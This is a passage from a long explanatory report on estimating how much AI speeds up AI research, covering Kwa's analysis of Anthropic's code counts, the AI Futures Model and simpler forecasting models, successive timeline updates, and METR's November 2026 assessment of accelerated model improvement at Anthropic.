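| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use unless other work keeps up with it, so researchers move most of their time away from coding. AI must then have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code in the time left. If σ is high, code can replace other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller coding uplift would explain the same output. The labour uplift comes out about the same in both cases, because the coding uplift is larger when extra code is less useful.

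That they cancel so well is partly luck. For σ close to 1, each increase of one in σ changes the labour uplift by a fraction of approximately

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. When M is 8, the change is only about 2%. If code output rose to thirty times the old level, the same equations would give a labour uplift of 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. The method will therefore become less useful if output keeps growing.

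The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but was very unsure about it. An eightfold rise would imply a labour uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The code count may also rule out very low values of σ. If researchers split their time evenly between coding and other work, and needed the two in fixed proportions, they could at most double their useful code, because spending the whole week on other work would only double that work. Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that Anthropic's contributors spend more than 17% of their time coding and code less than 23 times as fast as before, which puts σ at 0.5 or more. This is evidence against Amdahl's law as a description of how faster coding speeds up research, but only if researchers spend their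 time sensibly. Someone convinced that other work is a strict bottleneck could instead conclude that much of the new code is useless.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up high-stakes coding only by the cube root of its speedup on low-stakes coding. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total code implies a speedup of about 23 times for low-stakes coding and 2.8 times for high-stakes coding. The labour uplift falls to 2.49, and ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 as the original share of low-stakes coding goes from 90% to 30%.

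### What the extra code is worth

These results assume that the new lines are as good as the old ones. The simplest reason for doubt is that AI may write longer code for the same job. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial had done tasks both with and without AI, and METR estimated that their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa took 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the rise from eightfold to 4.4-fold. In the version with two kinds of code, the labour uplift then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

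Kwa doubted that the verbosity of AI-written code could explain more than a factor of about two. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models didn't seem much more verbose, so most of the later growth probably has some other cause.

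That cause may be work that people would never have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. In a bigger example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic cites them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they may be worth far less than four years of an engineer's time.

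The CES function already allows for some of this, because each additional line adds less value than the last. The estimate would fall further only if there were more low-value code than the function predicts. This could easily happen if people don't spend their time well. They may program with AI because it is more fun than the alternatives or because company policy encourages it. They may also fail to notice when AI slows them down, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Kwa expected poor use of time to become a bigger problem as AI becomes more useful, whereas verbosity should have a roughly constant effect.

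The count may also include a lot of code that has little to do with research. Anthropic sells software products as well as training AI models, and its "active contributors" are all the people who have added code in the past year, whatever their job. If salespeople had started to write small programs, they would probably lower the average, making the estimate too low. But if most of the growth were in product code, the average would overstate the research speedup.

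The speedup could be higher than the basic estimate, because Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all this, Kwa settled on about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate and thought the true figure was unlikely to be below 2. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR did not share, and noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

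Nate Rush, who had co-written the report on METR's first trial, was one of those who disagreed. Rush found a labour uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher, but thought Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from one measurement. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of what remains has almost no value, the amount of useful code has risen by a factor closer to 2.5 than to 8. Under Kwa's basic formula, that gives a labour uplift of about 1.6, nearly the same as Greenblatt's guess.

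Much of the disagreement is over how much of the new code is worth having, and Anthropic could find out more about that than outsiders could. For example, it could have an AI remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then compare how much is left. Judging whether the remaining code does anything important would be harder.

### Why progress had not doubled

In the system card that reported the fourfold uplift, Anthropic also estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In a passage that Kwa quotes, it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and said the gains were mostly in engineering work rather than research judgment. The difference between uplift and overall progress mattered because a model can reach the automated research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy by compressing roughly two years of progress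 into one.

On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Anthropic attributed the faster improvement to human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. It gave further details to outside reviewers but did not publish them.

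Anthropic also pointed out that the trend up to Mythos Preview reflected help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thought this argument was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should do so even more. Some staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in the weeks after they started using it. Anthropic looked into these cases and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. The system card for its successor, Mythos 5, places that model's AI research abilities on the expected trend and well below those of Anthropic's human engineers.

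Even the highest estimates of labour uplift are compatible with less than a doubling of overall progress. These are the results of Greenblatt's conversion rule, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and software responsible for two-thirds of progress:

| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
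| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Square root of eight | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Todd started from a labour uplift of about 1.6 and reached the same result as the first row. All four estimates put the overall speedup below 2, so Anthropic's statement does little to help choose between them. The lower rows are hard to square with Anthropic's phrase "well short of" a doubling, but Anthropic also assumed that labour matters less than Greenblatt assumed it does.

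Kwa did not find it reassuring that progress had not doubled. Kwa applies the threshold to the speed of research, so a company reaches it only at a labour uplift of about 3.5, by which time AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding. The threshold also excludes any speedup from additional computing power, which was tripling every year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, the combined input to research would grow about fivefold, but AI labour would account for only a factor of 2.

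## The AI Futures Model and the simpler models of 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two forecasts behind *AI 2027* with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It uses the same equations from the 2010s to superintelligence, instead of starting again at the superhuman coder (SC). It also includes experiment compute and diminishing returns to research.

### How the simulation works

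The simulation repeats one cycle. Kwa, who had discussed the model with its developers, set out the steps in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

1. AI and people share the coding. The fraction of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A CES function with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one-third combines the tasks, so the ones AI can't do hold back the total. The model then takes roughly the square root, which converts parallel uplift into serial uplift.
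2. A second CES function, with σ at about 0.87, combines coding labour with experiment compute. The result is experiment throughput, or how many experiments the company gets through.
3. The model multiplies throughput by research taste, which determines how much the company gains from each experiment. The product is research effort.
4. Software efficiency S grows at a rate of research effort × S^(1−b), where b again measures how quickly improvements get harder.

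Better software and more chips then raise effective compute, and the more capable AI takes over more of the coding.

Faster coding alone does little to speed up research in this model. In comments on METR's research note, Lifland estimated that AI helped a leading company at the turn of 2026 as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers would, which is a serial uplift of 1.34. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by about 15 times if experiment compute and research taste stayed the same. With that ceiling, the second CES function converts a serial uplift of 1.34 into a research speedup of 1.1, the same figure Lifland gave for the model's output. A serial uplift of 10 would double the speed of research, and an uplift of 100 would make it about 3.5 times as fast, compared with the factor of 5 that *AI 2027* assumed. The ceiling is very uncertain, with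 a 90% range from 2 to 201.

### The three stages

The first stage ends when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. To predict when that will be, the forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. They plot the horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time because companies can't keep increasing their spending and hiring at recent rates. If those increases slow, the horizon will grow more slowly each year, even if each unit of effective compute still adds as much as before.

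A commenter on the December post doubted this choice, pointing out that progress in computer chips had correlated slightly better with time than with investment. Another replied that a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues had found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than the date did. The choice makes little difference while investment grows steadily, but it matters for forecasts that run into the 2030s.

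The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and its length depends mostly on research taste. The forecasters assume that the best researcher in about a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. To estimate how quickly AI will cross that range, they looked at how quickly it had crossed the human range in other fields. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste improves slowly, then faster. As a check, Kokotajlo looked up when coding becomes about ten times as fast, which was May 2030 with his settings. By then, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which seemed reasonable to him.

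Research taste is the least tested part of the model. Under the model's rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as well, but Kwa wasn't sure that taste could be extrapolated far beyond the human range. Another commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, rather than having it as a general skill, and that it goes out of date as the field changes. If so, an AI's taste would depend on how many experiments it had learned from, and a shortage of compute for experiments would limit its taste as well as how many experiments it could run.

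In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The AI Futures Project reports that some takeoffs in its simulations last only months, while others stall until the company gets more computers.

### When better taste is enough

In this model, a shortage of experiment compute eventually limits the gains from faster coding, but not the gains from better research taste. A company that doubles its taste gets twice as much from the same experiments. The forecasters therefore expect taste to drive any very fast takeoff. They call the extreme case a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste keep accelerating progress without more chips or faster coding.

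Suppose each doubling of software efficiency improves AI's taste by k doublings. If nothing else changes, research effort is proportional to S^k, and the equation for diminishing returns becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(k−b)

Growth speeds up if k is greater than b, meaning that better software improves taste faster than further improvements get harder. Each doubling of the research speedup then takes

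2^(b/k − 1)

times as long as the one before. In Lifland's median case, b is 0.315 and k is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The assumptions of *AI 2027* gave a ratio between 0.64 and 0.78. The difference builds up quickly. At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take about three times as long as the first one did. At 1.2 they take 26 times as long.

Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The forecasters called their value of b fairly aggressive, and it is near the bottom of the range in METR's note. A higher value would slow takeoff further.

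Both parameters are uncertain and their medians are close, so many simulations fall on the other side of the threshold. With Lifland's settings, successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. Takeoff isn't necessarily slow in the rest, because companies keep adding chips and faster coding still helps a little. In half of all simulations, AI goes from AC to superintelligence within about five years.

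Lifland's median for that interval was two years, shorter than the model's. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and it doesn't account for companies switching to research that needs fewer experiments once labour becomes plentiful. Lifland expected both of these factors to shorten takeoff.

An early first stage also tends to be followed by a fast second one. Among simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a lower ratio than the *AI 2027* median. Finding that coding needs little additional compute would be some evidence that the remaining steps also need little. A forecaster who moves t1 earlier in the arrival formula should therefore probably raise m too.

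### Where the five years came from

With median parameters and superexponential growth, the *AI 2027* time horizon model gives January 2027 for the SC. The AI Futures Model gives December 2031, which is five years later. The forecasters divided the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker speedups before the SC | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
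| Counting experiment compute | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the two-year difference is that the old model ignored diminishing returns. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold but would still make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as efficient as they can be. The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because it compared people and AI at the same stage of research.

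The other cause is that AI provides a smaller speedup on the way to the SC in the new model. The programming error in the old speedup formula, which titotal had noticed, accounts for about half of that reduction. The forecasters attributed the rest to their choice of formula, which was more optimistic than the new model even without the error.

About seven months of the change in parameters came from new data, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old median settings predicted. The forecasters noted that this estimate leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, a new Anthropic model that did well on the 50% horizon. So at least three of the five years come from a different description of how research works, and only a small part comes from what AI systems did in 2025. Lifland's corrections during 2025 had already made the old model's median more than two years later, so much of the shift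 had happened before December.

The forecasters' personal opinions changed less than the model's forecasts, because Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. Lifland's median for coding automation went from 2030 to 2032, though for a less demanding milestone, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to 2030. Several newspapers reported a bigger change. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median, and had mistaken Lifland's settings, which the website showed by default, for Kokotajlo's view.

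### Kwa's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa thought that made it hard to understand and easy to overfit. In February 2026, METR published Kwa's alternative, which has eight and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It consists of two equations. The first describes software progress:

rate of change of S = [L/(1−f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−b)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As under Amdahl's law, automation multiplies human labour by 1/(1−f). The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The second equation gives the automated fraction:

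f/(1−f) = (C × S/E)^v

C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads after that.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the date of automation | Time-horizon trend | Growth of effective compute |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight | None |
| Labour and experiment compute | CES, σ about 0.87 | Cobb-Douglas |
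| Complete automation | Possible | Never |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Not separate |

Kwa deliberately made three of these choices conservative. The model excludes superexponential growth in time horizons, substitution between tasks and complete automation. The Cobb-Douglas function is less conservative because it lets research speed up without limit as compute grows. Kwa thought this made little difference over the relevant period, in which the ratio of labour to compute changes by at most a factor of 10 to 100.

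The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. Kwa gives the date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, and puts little weight on the exact year. By 2035, in most simulations, software is at least a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

A rough calculation gives a date close to the model's. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, going from one-third automation to 99% requires about 3.5 million times as much effective compute. At the model's starting rates, software becomes five times as efficient each year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows thirteenfold. At that rate, the transition would take just under six years from January 2026. Automation therefore mostly makes up for diminishing returns and the slower growth of compute after 2029.

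Automation speeds up research only modestly because Kwa gave labour a small exponent, α, of between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, people's labour is multiplied by 100, but research goes only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as it would without automation. Kwa observed that growth in compute affected research output more than growth in labour did.

The result depends most on b and v. Kwa found that only a combination of strongly diminishing returns and slowly spreading automation would push 99% automation past 2036, and suspected that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless people deliberately slowed AI down or progress stalled. In the stall Kwa described, growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and companies find nothing new to spend their resources on. Forecasters in the new-paradigm branch expect something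 very like that, so they have little reason to rely on the 2036 limit.

Lifland thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that people's own forecasts should be less certain than the simulations. Another commenter expected economic bottlenecks to matter a great deal, but adding them to the model delayed its forecast by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute had larger effects.

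### One parameter and twenty-one years

Kwa's main objection to the AI Futures Model was its dependence on time horizons. One parameter sets how much shorter or longer each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considered time horizons too poorly defined for anyone to settle the parameter's value.

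The effect is so large partly because the AC requires such a long horizon. Lifland's median was 125 years of human work, whereas Kokotajlo's was three. When Kokotajlo switched to plain exponential growth and kept his other settings unchanged, the AC arrived only five years later, in 2034. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI needs before coding stops being the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was excessive.

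More fundamentally, a commenter on the December post pointed out that the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite is about how the horizon relates to capability, and gives no reason to think the capability itself will arrive sooner. Lifland answered that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI could replace programmers. That is true if the horizon measures what it is supposed to, but no one has measured a horizon of years.

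Kwa proposed measuring uplift instead, and tried to show that even rough estimates rule out the latest dates. If AI was as useful at the start of 2026 as having 1.6 times as many engineers, Amdahl's law implies that it was doing 37.5% of the work. A year earlier, the share was at most 20%. On Kwa's curve, the ratio of automated to unautomated work therefore grew 2.4-fold that year, while time horizons grew about eightfold. If that relationship holds, AI reaches 95% automation before about 2045, at a horizon of 14 years, far below Lifland's 125.

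Lifland then corrected the starting figure from 1.6 to 1.8. With that change alone, the same arithmetic gives a horizon of about one year instead of 14. This strengthens Kwa's case against late dates, but it also supports Lifland's reply that existing estimates of uplift were too poor to narrow the forecast much. The two agreed that uplift might become the better basis by the end of 2026.

### The April update

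The forecasters kept using time horizons for the time being. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and the latest models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

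Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an AC needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The trend constrains the forecast only loosely, since the same horizon measurements give a different date if a forecaster changes the required horizon.

The forecasters also looked at evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies continued to predict automated research sooner than the forecasters did. Both forecasters moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

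### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave coding uplift the most weight in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had wanted to do this since December, when he wrote that a good study of coding uplift every six months would give a much better trend than time horizons.

The main advantage of using uplift is that the level needed for full coding automation is less uncertain. Lifland explained on AXRP that by the time AI can replace a company's last human programmer, it will probably be much better than people at most coding tasks, so uplift should already be high. The full model's median for uplift at that point is 32. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20 because the model doesn't allow for companies using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The choice between 20 and 32 matters far less than the choice between a time horizon of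 one year and one of 125 years.

The simple version of the method has three parameters. It assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If U0 is the uplift today, T is the doubling time and UAC is the uplift at the AC, the wait is

T × log2[(UAC − 1)/(U0 − 1)]

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2 and the doubling time at 5 months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, this comes to 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

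Both of the other parameters are much less certain than the finish line. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value, from METR's second trial, and weighed it against the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff poll and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for all research labour. The wait from August 2026, in months, is very different at the two ends of that range:

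| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 26 | 52 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The doubling time is harder to estimate than the level, because it requires comparable measurements from different dates. Kokotajlo relied mainly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, meaning uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

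He acknowledged that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argued that this shouldn't affect the doubling time unless the bias grew. If people always report twice the true extra speed, the reported figure still doubles at the right rate. This is a good argument if the surveys are otherwise alike, but Anthropic's February and April surveys were not. People may also exaggerate more as coding agents become more impressive.

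METR's survey of technical workers suggests a slower trend, with the extra value of their work doubling about every seven months between March 2025 and March 2026. Using seven months instead of five would move Kokotajlo's date from May 2028 to early 2029. The survey covers all of their work, not just coding, and relied on their memory of the year before, so it is hardly stronger evidence than Anthropic's.

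The forecasters replaced the time horizons that METR measures, which nobody can interpret once they get long, with uplift, which is easy to interpret but hard to measure. Lifland found this frustrating. He told AXRP that the time-horizon tasks were nearly exhausted just as uplift was becoming harder to measure.

The full AI Futures Model uses uplift slightly differently. Its automation curve has to match today's uplift, and previously it also had to reach complete automation at the effective compute implied by the time horizon. The August version instead requires uplift to be growing at the rate the forecaster enters, then calculates how much effective compute an AC needs. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first and faster as the AC gets closer, because each additional task AI automates removes a larger share of the remaining bottleneck on coding.

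### The revenue method

The third method extrapolates revenue. In December, the AI Futures Project had tried a very simple version, in which AI companies' revenue started at about $20 billion a year and kept growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Lifland considered this much weaker evidence than the model. Fast-growing companies nearly always slow down, and in his view, predicting when AI companies will slow down requires predicting what AI will be able to do.

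The August version makes revenue depend on capability instead of time. The leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Each then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. In this version, slower data-centre construction would correctly delay the predicted revenue. But the method leaves out how many chips a company reserves for its customers and how much profit it makes on those chips, which also affect revenue.

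With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave similar dates for the AC. This agreement made him somewhat more confident, since he had chosen the parameters without calculating the results. He also compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. It had been about 75% as fast, which points to an AC in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would point to early 2028.

The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. One person chose all the parameters, probably with a rough date already in mind, and the forecasters admitted they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The three methods also use the same projections of compute and staff, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

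### Three forecasters, three dates

The forecasters combined the methods using their own weights and then adjusted the results by judgement. These are their August forecasts for the AC:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

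The dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they assumed this, so any change in the dates since April may be partly due to a change in what was being forecast.

Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's date. It is about six months earlier than his simple extrapolation, partly because uplift accelerates near the AC. Lifland moved the forecast later to allow for shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar allowance in 2025, when the original model's errors turned out to be large. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of Halstead's concerns was that AI's judgment and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become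 the bottleneck, at which point uplift would stop growing exponentially.

The same update changed the forecast for the period after the AC in two opposing ways. The model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimates of research taste after seeing unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, in which the Anthropic model Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. He now estimated that AI's taste improves about 10% faster with effective compute than he had thought, and that the best researchers get 4 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, up from 3.7. With everything else unchanged, these estimates raise k from 0.248 to about 0.29, still just below b. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast taste improves was already about 30% higher than Lifland's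 new one, which would be enough to put k above b.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the AC have both moved earlier since December but have stayed about two years apart. That gap has grown relative to the time remaining. Lifland's expected wait was about one and a half times as long as Kokotajlo's in December and nearly three times as long by August.

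## The November 2026 assessment at Anthropic and the forecasts revised after it

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, he and all his co-authors thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration.

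Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

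The previous year's staff surveys and code counts measured how much AI helped people work. METR instead looked at how quickly the resulting models improved and tried to judge how much of the change was due to AI.

### The index and the doubling

METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress in points gained per year on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

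The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on LessWrong. That is double the earlier pace, so the earlier trend was about 15. If AECI has the same relationship to efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues found for Epoch AI's index, 15 points a year corresponds to roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute, and 29 points to more than eightyfold.

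METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The published data don't settle which explanation is right.

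Another difficulty is that Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. A single jump would raise the slope of a line fitted to the whole year, even if progress on either side of the jump was no faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. When dprkay replotted METR's data, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well, which is still an acceleration but a noticeably smaller one.

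METR's overall judgement allowed for much of this uncertainty, as it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming too easy for its models. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure in public models.

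### The share due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%. This estimate does not apply to the whole year's gains, because METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and did so. It also cautioned that much of this evidence could plausibly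 be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a two-stage model, this is a point well before full automation, though AI may already have nearly doubled the pace.

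### Anthropic's August risk report

In the same investigation, METR had access to the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

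METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking that AI might accelerate research substantially before it could replace researchers. The August figures suggest this concern was reasonable.

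Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company must either observe or expect such a pace, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and had told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

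### From a doubling to 1.7

On the same day, the AI Futures Project published its revised forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's estimates to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. A simple calculation gives roughly the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone brings it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Using METR's rounder figure of 2 instead of 1.9 gives 1.8.

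This is a pace of progress, and it takes a much larger labour uplift to produce it. Under Greenblatt's conversion rule, a labour uplift of 1.7 makes software progress 1.34 times as fast and overall progress only 1.23 times as fast. To get from labour to an overall pace of 1.7, the calculation runs the other way:

1. Software supplies two-thirds of progress, so it must go (1.7 − 1/3)/(2/3), or 2.05, times as fast.
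2. Labour has an exponent of 0.55, so the labour uplift must be 2.05^(1/0.55), or about 3.7.

Even 3.7 is too low if the acceleration has lasted for some time. Cotra pointed out that, because of diminishing returns, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose research effort would triple every year without AI. Keeping software progress at twice its old rate requires effort to grow ninefold a year, so AI must supply an extra factor of three each year. If research effort is proportional to the square root of labour, as in Cotra's simple version, the labour uplift has to triple every six months, so an uplift of 4 at the start has to reach 12 six months later.

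Cotra guessed, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic needed an uplift of about 10 by October. In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, the reported uplift had reached 12, which is close to her guess. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and earlier surveys of this kind probably gave figures that were too high, so the agreement supports her guess less than it seems to.

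### A result the model had almost excluded

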